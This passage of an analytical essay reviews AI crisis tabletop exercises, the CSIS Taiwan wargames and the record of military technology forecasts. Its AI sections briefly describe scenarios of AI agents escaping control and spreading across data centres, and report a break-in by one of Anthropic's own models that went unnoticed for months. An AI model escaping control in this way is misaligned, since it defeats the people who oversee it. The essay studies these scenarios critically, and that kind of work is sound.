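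Girven names another scenario, Cyber Surprise, and the series has since moved on to biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Players disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They wanted better disease surveillance and early warning more than any other capability.

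*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions that used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, the players were 15 to 20 senior officials, acting as cabinet members in a country whose government had publicly backed a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against its developer, the ministers had to admit a failure of their own and damage a company they considered a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and freely downloadable weights. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over the new model, so plans that relied on the developer's cooperation no longer worked.

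The European officials had no agreed threshold for when a run of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding. Somani and colleagues had warned of this gap a year earlier, based on research rather than an exercise. Finding the same gap by two different methods is better evidence than repeating either one would have been.

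Players in these exercises also asked for similar kinds of information. In Robot Insurgency they wanted to know who was responsible, in Two Moonshots whether the claims about AGI were true, and in Europe how dangerous the model was, without having to trust its developer. Governments may well lack this sort of knowledge, but the players' requests are weak evidence that they do, because scriptwriters withhold information to create tension and players naturally ask for what is missing.

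### Rival teams in Intelligence Rising

The players in RAND's exercise are all on the same side, but Intelligence Rising divides them into four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began to develop this role-playing game in the late 2010s. The teams race to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

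On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its research effort among branches of AI. No team knows what the others have chosen for that turn. The facilitator then works out what happens (adjudication), using scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The results shape the next turn. The designers call this a tabletop exercise, but it is also a kind of wargame because it has rival teams and adjudicated moves.

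Some patterns recurred across the games. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole one another's model weights and algorithms. Several teams often developed the most advanced AI at about the same time, and losing players often used military action to stop the winners from deploying it. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

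These patterns are best treated as hypotheses about how a race could go rather than as predictions, because they depend on who played and who adjudicated. Most of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all the conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. The three facilitators who drew the lessons had also helped to design the game and decided the results of players' actions during play. A facilitator who believes that races lead to war may be more likely to rule that a risky move starts one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators can push the story in particular directions. They also had written records on the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games.

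### Gaming a problem nobody understands yet

RAND justifies its exercises as preparation for crises. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues accept that AGI is hypothetical and that people disagree about what it is. They think its effects could be large but are hard to foresee, so the US government will probably respond to one crisis after another rather than rely mainly on policies made in advance. Contingency plans would then be valuable. A game can also help analysts learn which factors matter in a problem, and how those factors affect one another, by showing what players need to know before they can decide.

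This is a good defence of using exercises to look for gaps, a task that does not require a representative sample. If a single group asks for a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and discovers that nobody has one, the government has something to check. The prediction that policy will mostly follow crises is less well supported, and it could become self-fulfilling if officials use it to justify delaying legislation.

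The exercises cannot show how likely the crisis is. The Robot Insurgency script would be the same whether the chance of such an event were one in ten or one in ten million, and players would presumably react in much the same way. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control because of its severity, since people often describe the potential harm as very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from the foundation Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. It states that donors have no influence over its findings.

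The exercises also cannot show which response would work, because the second turn brings the same news whatever the players did in the first. They learn that the agents have spread whether they isolated data centres on the first day or did nothing. In wargames between great powers, by contrast, rules or umpires determine what each side's moves achieve. The script also makes it unrealistically easy to identify the culprit. Players get a confirmed answer within a week, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models.

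Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with changes. Some players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or find that the government has already protected its infrastructure. Others might receive finished playbooks to criticise. If groups with quick attribution made better use of the first turn, that would help RAND judge which capability to build first. The exercises would not show whether the playbooks would stop a real AI agent, because the scriptwriter decides what the agent in the game can do.

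### Does imagining a crisis make it seem likelier?

A player may leave one of these exercises more worried than before. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this effect for decades. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the result as well made no difference. In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

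The usual explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If that is right, imagining an event should not make it seem more likely when it is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) found in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that imagining an illness could raise or lower its judged likelihood, depending on how easy it was to imagine. In two experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

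This suggests that AI exercises may distort how officials compare dangers as well as raise their general level of concern. Robots killing people in Los Angeles are easy to picture, partly because many films have shown something similar. The loss of influence that Moon and Boudreaux model, in which a board gradually begins to adopt whatever an AI recommends, has no dramatic scene to remember. Officials who rehearsed both scenarios might come away more afraid of the robots, whichever danger was greater.

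Repetition may strengthen the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine pleasant, unpleasant and neutral encounters with people they knew, in familiar places, within the next five years. On the final day the students imagined each event either once or four times, then rated its plausibility from 1 to 5. The average rating for unpleasant events was 2.27 after one imagining and 2.77 after four. Pleasant events rose from 2.47 to 2.81. The rise for neutral events, from 2.66 to 2.79, was small enough to be chance. Students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones after one imagining, but not after four. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* reports a similar rise in plausibility with repetition.

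None of these experiments involved security officials or AI. Szpunar and Schacter's students imagined events in their own lives, and rated how plausible they were rather than how likely, because likelihood ratings might all have been close to zero. A RAND player, by contrast, spends two hours arguing with colleagues, some of whom may call the scenario absurd. The experiments therefore make it believable that an exercise affects its players, but they do not show how large the effect is or whether it lasts beyond that day.

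Facilitators see these scenarios more often than anyone else. Each of Intelligence Rising's three facilitators ran at least 15 games, and all three report becoming significantly more concerned about the consequences of an AI race, particularly a direct military conflict. They may have learned something true about races, but their concern could also have grown because they watched many imaginary races end badly, or because real AI improved very quickly over the same four years.

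Becoming more worried after an exercise is not always a mistake. Suppose a player thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI agents will escape on a large scale, and a 10 percent chance that the government would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by this route is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 0.2 percent. If the exercise reveals that the government really has no way to shut down the affected machines, the player might reasonably raise the second figure to 50 percent, which brings the total to 1 percent. But if the player also raises the chance of an escape from 2 to 4 percent because the story was vivid, the total doubles to 2 percent, and nothing in the exercise supports that doubling.

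For their workshop in Canada, Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside the question of which AI future was most likely, but they urge governments to act partly because of the scenarios' "increasing plausibility". A day spent discussing the scenarios is not evidence that they have become more plausible, though advances in AI may be.

AI companies now hold their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They aim partly to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, but many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months. That expectation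 may be the reason for the exercises, or partly a result of them.

RAND could easily test which of these possibilities is right. It could survey players before the exercise in some sessions, chosen at random, and after it in the others, asking how likely they think a large-scale escape is and, separately, how well they think the government would cope. If the exercise only exposes gaps in preparation, answers to the second question should differ between the two groups and answers to the first should not. With as many players as Viral Uplift had, RAND could probably detect a difference of half a point on a five-point scale, like the shift for unpleasant events in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment.

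## Wargames of war between great powers

In a wargame, unlike in RAND's scripted AI exercises, a commander who sends an aircraft carrier within range of enemy missiles may lose it for the rest of the game. The outcome therefore depends heavily on adjudication, the step that decides whether the missiles hit.

An operational wargame covers a military campaign that lasts weeks or months. Two teams give orders to forces on a map, learn the results and give new orders. Some designers leave all the pieces in view, while others hide each team's forces from the other, which imitates the confusion of war but slows the game.

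CSIS produced one of the most fully documented public wargames, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) explain in *The First Battle of the Next War* how they built the game and what happened when they ran it 24 times. The Smith Richardson Foundation, an American grant-maker, funded the project.

### How the rules decide a battle

An umpire can decide outcomes by judgement, which is quick and copes with unexpected moves, but another umpire might rule differently. The CSIS team relied mainly on written rules. It based some of them on past operations, using Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, for example, to estimate how fast China could land troops. It based others on combined estimates of how well each weapon works.

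Suppose that Chinese bombers fire supersonic missiles at American warships. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 15 percent of the missiles malfunction. The ships fire two interceptors at each of the others. Each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, so 9 percent of the missiles get past both. Jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70 percent of those, and a tenth of the remainder miss. The share that hits is

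0.85 × 0.09 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.021

or about one in fifty. The designers then allow for a serious blunder by either side and turn the result into a table for a 20-sided die. One roll settles the fate of a salvo of 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two, and 18 or 19 three. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships. By the designers' reckoning, 7.4 percent of supersonic missiles hit on average, which is more than three times the share that the multiplication gives.

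In the worked example, 24 bombers launch 96 missiles, in four salvos, at two destroyers and a cruiser. The dice rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which produce three hits. Each ship takes one hit, and all three are put out of action. The chance of four rolls without a hit is less than 1 percent.

Because the designers published these figures, other people can dispute them. The designers themselves consider the 70 percent figure for interceptors optimistic. They cite a historical record in which 34 of 124 missiles, or 27 percent, hit warships that were alert and defending themselves, so in some runs they let 25 percent of missiles hit. That change helped the American side because China had far more ships exposed to attack.

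### One turn of the Taiwan game

Each turn in the CSIS game represents three and a half days. Most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks of war. CSIS designed the game so that players could finish in a day. The main map divides the western Pacific into hexagons about 600 kilometres across, and each counter stands for a squadron of 24 fighters, a group of four submarines or a task force of surface ships. An Army Times reporter visiting in August 2022 saw players around two maps of the Pacific, one with blue blocks for American forces and one in red for the Chinese view. A detailed map of Taiwan was in another room.

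The first turn opens with a Chinese bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force. The designers worked out the bombardment's effects in advance to save time. The Chinese team then aims its longer-range missiles at American and Japanese ships and airfields, but it faces a dilemma. Under the most likely assumptions, Japan enters the war only if China attacks Japanese bases or American bases in Japan. Sparing those bases may keep Japan out but leaves the American aircraft there intact.

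Both teams now give orders for the next half-week, and they cannot revise them on the second day in response to losses on the first. The American team might send bombers to fire at the invasion fleet from a distance, submarines into the Taiwan Strait and fighters to patrol overhead. Fighters from distant bases spend much of their time in transit, so they contribute less. The American team can also use a cyberattack to cut the power at some Chinese ports, which lowers China's shipping capacity by 20 percent for that turn. Each such attack works only once.

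The surviving Chinese ships carry troops to Taiwan. The rules limit how many tons they can carry, and each battalion uses part of that capacity. Supplies for troops already on the island use it too, so every landing leaves less room for the next. Play then moves to the map of Taiwan, which is divided into hexagons 30 kilometres across. Taiwanese units try to reach the beachhead while Chinese aircraft slow them down. The second turn starts with the remaining ships, missiles and battalions, so a transport sunk in the first turn delivers nothing in later turns either.

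### The results of 24 runs

The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions, each with two possible values, which gives 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible scenarios. It played very few of them. In three runs, which the designers call the base scenario, every assumption had its most likely value. The other runs changed one or more assumptions in favour of one side. The table gives averages, except in the last row, which describes a single run.

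| Scenario | Campaign time | Share of Taiwan in Chinese hands at the end | US combat aircraft lost | US ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 days | 7% | 270 | 17 |
| Pessimistic for the US side | 21 days | 17% | 484 | 14 |
| Optimistic for the US side | 7 days | 2% | 200 | 8 |
| No US intervention | 70 days | 100% | none | none |

China lost two of the three base runs decisively. In the third, its troops captured the port of Tainan but could not use it under American air attack. Runs with pessimistic assumptions mostly ended in stalemate, and none ended in a clear Chinese victory. But the war was very destructive in every run. In the base runs, China lost an average of 138 major ships, and the United States lost two aircraft carriers each time. Cancian and colleagues estimate that three weeks of fighting would cause about half as many American casualties as 20 years of war in Iraq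 and Afghanistan.

To find out what a Chinese victory would take, the designers built an extreme scenario and named it Ragnarok, after the world-ending battle of Norse myth. In it, Japan refuses to let American aircraft fly from its territory, and China neutralises American bombers. China wins, and the United States loses four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, and 15 submarines.

Some assumptions that experts dispute hardly affected the results. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles struck, so better American fighters or pilots made little difference. Whether one American missile, the JASSM-ER, can hit a moving ship mattered much more. The United States used up its whole stock of about 450 specialised long-range anti-ship missiles within a week in every base run. It also has thousands of JASSM-ERs, a related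 missile, but public documents do not make clear whether they can hit moving ships. The base scenario assumes that they can to some extent, and all the pessimistic runs assume that they cannot. When this was the only change, the designers report one decisive Chinese defeat and two stalemates that were going against China. Most of the pessimistic runs changed at least three other assumptions, so their worse results cannot be attributed entirely to the missile.

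The players' choices also made a large difference to the results. In the pessimistic runs, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed squadrons to bases near Taiwan and others held back. One player on the Chinese side tried to defend China's coast while invading, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. If CSIS had stopped after that game, it would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless.

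The share of games that China lost depends on how often CSIS chose to play each scenario, so it can't be read as the probability that China would lose a war. If CSIS had played the version without American intervention ten more times, China would probably have won ten more games, with no change in the real balance of forces. Estimating the likelihood of a Chinese victory requires the probability of each scenario as well as the result of playing it, and the games provide only the result.

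### Blockade and coercion

The invasion game also assumes that China decides to invade. Cancian and colleagues say that modelling an invasion does not mean one is likely. They suggest that a blockade is an alternative with less military risk and might appeal more to cautious leaders in Beijing.

CSIS later tested a blockade in 26 more games and published the results in July 2025. At the launch event (*Report Launch*), the researchers said such a crisis might begin with the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for Taiwan. CSIS's *Lights Out* concludes that China could cause serious hardship, especially by cutting off energy supplies, but that a blockade would not be an easy or safe option for Beijing. Each side would face pressure to escalate, and a large war could follow. The invasion report had given lower risk as a reason China might prefer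 a blockade, but the later games make that reason look weaker.

For *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective*, Michaels and Williams (2025) brought 25 experts to Syracuse University for two days in August 2025 and had them plan China's campaign. The group included former officials of the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, and about half its members had studied the Chinese military or the Communist Party. The experts mostly debated three plans: firing a limited number of missiles and then issuing an ultimatum, escalating step by step without attacking American forces, or trying to cripple those forces at the start.

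Most participants arrived expecting a surprise attack on American forces. When they had to justify one from Beijing's side, they saw little sense in it, because China might never have to fight the Americans if it left them alone. The plan they found most plausible combined precise strikes on Taiwan's military with generous terms of surrender, including local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. They disagreed about whether anybody in Taiwan would believe such an offer after Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong, and about whether China would choose a blockade.

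This was closer to a planning seminar than to the CSIS game, because the participants all worked on China's plan and no rival team tried to defeat it. Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set*, a critical reply, objects that many earlier games have included Chinese campaigns meant to keep the United States out, and that Michaels and Williams discount the risks of such a campaign. If China held its fire and the United States intervened anyway, for example, American bases and carriers would still be intact. Michaels and Williams acknowledge that their participants had biases and may have overcorrected for American misconceptions. The 25 participants, mostly American experts, can show that a plan is coherent, but their choices are weak evidence of which plan Chinese leaders prefer.

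### The same war with different results

These games have not consistently favoured one side. Kitchen's *Red Dragon Rising* reviewed twelve studies and games from 2016 to 2023. The three from before 2018 mostly favoured the United States and Taiwan, though with heavy losses. In the seven between 2018 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American side won one, lost four and drew two. The two after the invasion leaned towards the United States and Taiwan again.

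Kitchen attributes much of the decline to China's growing strength and the later recovery to what the war in Ukraine revealed about logistics, drones and determined defenders. Both explanations are reasonable, but the twelve studies used different scenarios. In one, the United States had to fight in Poland, Korea and Taiwan at once. Two were about small islands, not Taiwan itself. In a US Air Force game set in 2030, the American side had drones and other equipment that it did not yet have in reality, and it won. Another entry describes a single session of a commercial board game. Because the scenarios differed as well as the dates, the sequence of results is not a reliable measure of how the military balance shifted.

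Even games about the same invasion can differ because of one number in the rules. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game that American war colleges use for teaching, an American F-35 or a Chinese J-20 fighter destroys the other if its player rolls 7 or more on a 12-sided die, a 50 percent chance. Cancian and colleagues object that air forces in most wars have lost fewer than 1 percent of their aircraft per sortie (one flight by one aircraft), and only 2 percent in the Battle of Britain. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because one attack in a game can represent many flights. But at 2 percent per flight, a squadron would need about 34 flights per aircraft to lose half its strength. A designer who chooses the higher rate therefore decides much about the air war before play begins.

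Classified games are reputed to go worse for the United States. Clinton Hinote, an Air Force general, said in 2021 that the trend in his service's games was that "we were losing faster". Outsiders cannot check why. Cancian and colleagues point out that the Pentagon often plays unusually hard cases to test the limits of its forces, and that many leaked results support programmes that the agency running the game already favoured. These are good reasons not to treat a leaked defeat as a forecast. But the Pentagon may also know of weaknesses that public sources miss, so the CSIS game is not necessarily more accurate.

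### What the designers claim, and what critics dispute

The designers of the CSIS game say it shows a range of plausible outcomes and which assumptions change the result, but that it is "not predictive". Some wargamers claim even less for games. Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject, sees them as a source of questions that analysts should then study by other means. Ed McGrady, another veteran designer, thinks they work best for telling stories. Jon Compton, whose approach CSIS followed, instead wants games that have evidence-based rules and are played many times to produce data about a specific problem.

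Asking where a given finding came from resolves part of this dispute. Cancian and colleagues note that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan. This is a calculation from the number of missiles and the area of tarmac. It doesn't require a game, and playing one 24 times will not correct an error in it. The game adds information about interaction, such as how an American team changes its plans after losing the aircraft at those airfields.

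Timothy Heath, a researcher at RAND, argues that combat games are badly suited to the political questions people use them to answer. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023), he observes that a military decision depends mostly on facts about military forces, while a decision to start, widen or end a war depends on everything a leader cares about, including the economy, allies and public opinion. Designers usually add a crisis over Taiwan to the world as it is. That world contains all the reasons China and the United States have not fought, so players find themselves in a war that makes little sense.

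Heath would base political scenarios on the history of great powers that went to war. Such wars typically followed years of hostility and repeated crises, drew in many countries and lasted longer than military experts expected. Public games rarely explore a long war. Breeze (2025), in *The Art of War(games)*, found none that depicted the United States and China fighting for more than 30 days. However, the powers in Heath's cases did not face each other with large nuclear arsenals, and those arsenals may be one of the main reasons for the present peace. Heath accepts that any such comparison would be imperfect.

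The CSIS designers acknowledge that their players act as military commanders and make no political or nuclear decisions, and that whether Japan joins the war is an assumption they change between runs. But they also recommend ways to strengthen deterrence, and Chinese leaders are deterred only if they believe an invasion would fail and consider failure worse than doing nothing. The designers themselves worry that China might attack because it doubts that Americans would accept such heavy losses, and the game cannot test whether Chinese leaders think that way.

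Other critics worry more about who organises a game. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs research on wargames at the Hoover Institution, argues that organisers can get the result they want through their choice of players, rules and scenario. In the early twentieth century, supporters of air power persuaded the US Army War College to include aircraft in its games. The umpires restricted what the aircraft could do, so the aircraft achieved little, which gave opponents of air power new evidence. In April 2023 a congressional committee on China played a game about Taiwan while considering a large package of military aid. Its chairman, Mike Gallagher, concluded that the United States needed to "arm Taiwan to the teeth". Schneider thinks such games often reveal more about their players' interests than about the war. The committee's players discussed how to defend Taiwan but did not debate whether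 to.

The CSIS designers' best defence against the charge that organisers can steer a wargame is that they published their rules and ran the game repeatedly. Outsiders can inspect the odds, which makes a particular outcome harder to arrange. But these safeguards are incomplete. Cancian and colleagues write in one place that the same rules applied from the first run to the last, and in another that they made slight changes as players offered advice. Staff used their own judgement to score games that ended without a clear winner, and some of the models remained private pending a security review. These departures are modest, and probably none of them turned a rout into a victory. Schneider's point about the choice of question is harder to answer, because an invasion game keeps attention on invasion even when it is run honestly.

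In August 2022, before CSIS published its final report, the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) criticised CSIS and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for assuming that the United States and Japan would both fight. ICAS also thought China would rather jam American and Taiwanese electronics than begin with missile strikes, since killing American soldiers would risk a wider war. Three years later, the Syracuse group reached a similar conclusion about attacking American forces.

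The final CSIS report answers the first objection fairly well. It includes runs in which Japan or the United States stays neutral, and it ranks those two changes as the most helpful to China. So the designers and their critics agree that intervention decides the outcome but disagree about how likely it is. The game cannot settle that disagreement, because whether each country intervenes is an assumption of the game. ICAS also wants computer simulations in place of dice and tabletops. But a simulation needs the same assumptions, and Cancian and colleagues point out that a program following fixed rules may fly its aircraft into enemy defences where any human commander would pick another target.

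### Games that later events tested

Supporters of wargaming like to quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Navy in the Pacific during the Second World War. He said that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. This is good evidence that games prepare people for war but weaker evidence that they predict its course, because officers who have played almost every version of a war will have played something like the real one without knowing in advance which it was.

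Other games came closer to forecasting. In April 1914, as Breeze recounts, Russian officers rehearsed their plan to invade East Prussia with two armies. The officers playing Germany held up the northern army with a small force, moved the rest of their troops south and destroyed the southern army. Russia kept the plan, and in August the real German army did much the same at Tannenberg, where Russia suffered more than 120,000 casualties. In the 1960s, American officials played a series of games about Vietnam called Sigma. According to Schneider, the games indicated that bombing would not make North Vietnam surrender and that the United States would end up in a bloody stalemate. Senior officials, including the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, distrusted the games.

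People remember these cases because the games were right. Nobody has a complete list of the games that were wrong, so nobody can calculate a success rate like the one Friedman calculated for officials' estimates. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game* (2023) announces an open collection of wargames, which could help researchers compare old results with later events without selecting only the famous games.

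The models behind a game can fail even when their data are accurate. Cancian and colleagues relate that before the Gulf War of 1991, classified models with good data on weapons assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones and predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties. Some outside analysts used Israel's experience in the Six-Day War of 1967 and correctly expected far fewer. Peacetime tests can also mislead. The US Air Force expected one of its air-to-air missiles to hit 92 percent of the time, but in Vietnam it hit 13 percent. An error of that size in the JASSM-ER's expected performance could change the result of the Taiwan game.

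Some findings are too vague to test. In late March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, CSIS held three crisis simulations with researchers, military planners and congressional staff. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* concluded that the longer such a war lasts, the less likely it is to stay within one country. North Korea sent soldiers to fight for Russia in 2024, which might confirm the prediction, but a reader who took it to be about a war with NATO would want different evidence.

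Millennium Challenge 2002 is the usual example of a game gone wrong. It cost $250 million and combined a wargame with live training for thousands of American troops, about a year before the invasion of Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded an enemy that resembled Iraq or Iran. Within ten minutes, his forces sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The umpire ruled that this "wouldn't have happened", refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do. Van Riper stepped down as commander, and the American side won.

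Breeze calls the game rigged and links it to the trouble that weaker opponents later caused American forces in Iraq. The link is weak, because the game's most famous lesson concerned ships, while the occupation of Iraq went wrong on land. Restarting a game is not always dishonest. The organisers had real crews waiting to train, and a carrier's crew could not have trained if their ship had stayed sunk in the game. CSIS also played on after the Chinese fleet sank in one turn. But CSIS reported the early defeat and let later Chinese players try something else, while the umpire in 2002 stopped the enemy from trying its best idea again. The 2002 result also doesn't prove that real ships would have sunk, because it depended on the game's rules.

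### Wargames as experiments

When two runs of an ordinary wargame end differently, it is hard to say why. Cancian and colleagues give the example of two runs set up to differ only in how well Taiwan's army fights. In one, the players fire their missiles right away, and in the other they save them. Someone comparing the runs might conclude that the quality of Taiwan's army affects how fast the missiles run out, when the difference came from the players' habits.

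Researchers can deal with this by running the game as an experiment. They write two versions of a scenario that differ in one respect and assign groups of players to them at random. With enough groups, cautious and aggressive players are split about evenly between the versions, so a consistent difference in behaviour probably comes from what the researchers changed. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg did this with a crisis in which an enemy shoots down an aircraft. Some groups lost a drone and others a crewed plane, and the fate of the pilot also varied. Groups that lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint.

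This method can test a claim about deterrence or escalation more directly than a campaign game can. But it only shows how these players react to this scenario, and a president responsible for real pilots might react differently. It also requires many players, because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one observation. Suppose that 70 percent of groups retaliate after losing a crewed plane and 40 percent after losing a drone. Researchers would need about 40 groups for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With five players in a group, that makes 400 people, and a day-long game would be very hard to run 80 times.

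Computer players could repeat a wargame many times. In 2023 Cancian and colleagues mentioned AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned a strategy video game by playing it an enormous number of times, but thought that doing the same for a wargame would need a large team of expert programmers. Language models can now read a scenario and write orders in plain language without special training for each game. But a hundred games played by one model show how that model plays. Before using such games to study people, researchers would have to give the same scenarios to human experts and check that a change which makes the experts more cautious also makes the model more cautious.

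## The accuracy of past military technology forecasts

The designers of the CSIS game had to assume how weapons would perform about three years ahead. Planners who order a new tank or aircraft must look much further ahead, because a major American weapon can take about 20 years to go from concept to first use, often after ten or more years of research. Many forecasts of that length can now be checked against what happened, unlike estimates of an AI catastrophe, and researchers have graded some of them.

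Graders collect forecasts that carry a date, rewrite each one as a checkable claim, and ask judges whether it came true. They then compare the scores for different kinds of technology. Their choices along the way can greatly raise or lower the scores.

### Forecasts from the 1990s for 2020

The best-known study of military forecasts is Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", from five sets of predictions, most of them for 2020: a think-tank report, a news magazine article, the findings of an Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They left out statements that were too vague to assess, that concerned nuclear, chemical or biological warfare, or that concerned only naval or air operations.

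Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army gave 637 ratings of the statements in their own fields. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing rating rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

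The average score was 0.76. The study also includes other ways of counting. The third row below shows the sum of the figures Kott and Perconti give for two groups of statements.

| What counts as accurate | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| Statements that scored one half or more | 66 of 81 (81%) |
| Statements that scored more than one half | 59 of 81 (73%) |
| Statements that pointed to a promising line of research | 72 of 81 (89%) |

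In May 2025 the NATO Defense College published a restatement, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, which puts the accuracy at "76% or better" depending on the definition. The stricter count in the third row is slightly lower. The 89 percent figure comes from a much easier test, because a weapon that never works can remain a promising line of research for decades.

Forecasts about information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical force. The 38 statements about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged scores of 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally easy to predict, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 230 studies, or one in 30 if only scores above one half count as correct.

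Many of the 81 statements overlap, but those odds were calculated as if each were a separate piece of evidence. More than a dozen mention drones, so the spread of unmanned aircraft is counted many times. The forecasters also contradicted one another. Peters expected lasers and electromagnetic guns on combat aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected neither to be available on any ground or air platform. Their four statements make up nearly half of the nine in the lowest-scoring category, weapons for targets in direct view, and at most two of the four could come true. Statements in the information group also conflict over whether battlefield networks could carry pictures, so contradictions probably explain only part of the gap.

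### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Information technology forecasts were also more accurate than others in an older list, although its overall accuracy was much lower. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale.

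*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the grading in more detail. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the predictions met that standard. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months at a time and an inexpensive, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles.

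About 80 percent of the predictions on computers and communication were accurate, but no other field, including defence, did better than 50 percent. Albright suggests that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. Trends were a poor guide in other fields. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that extrapolating the historical pace of progress from 1966 would have greatly overestimated advances in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated them only in electronics.

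Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out at roughly 17 to 83 percent, which suggests that they put the first hundred higher still. If they gave each of the hundred a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was

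0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50 percent every time. Even Friedman's officials did better, since 57 percent of their "90 percent" statements about current affairs were true. Muehlhauser thinks this the likeliest reading of the book but not a certain one, because Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

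### Problems with the grades

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. In a wider review of forecasts that look at least ten years ahead, it concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. The review lists the studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti among those with many of the same defects.

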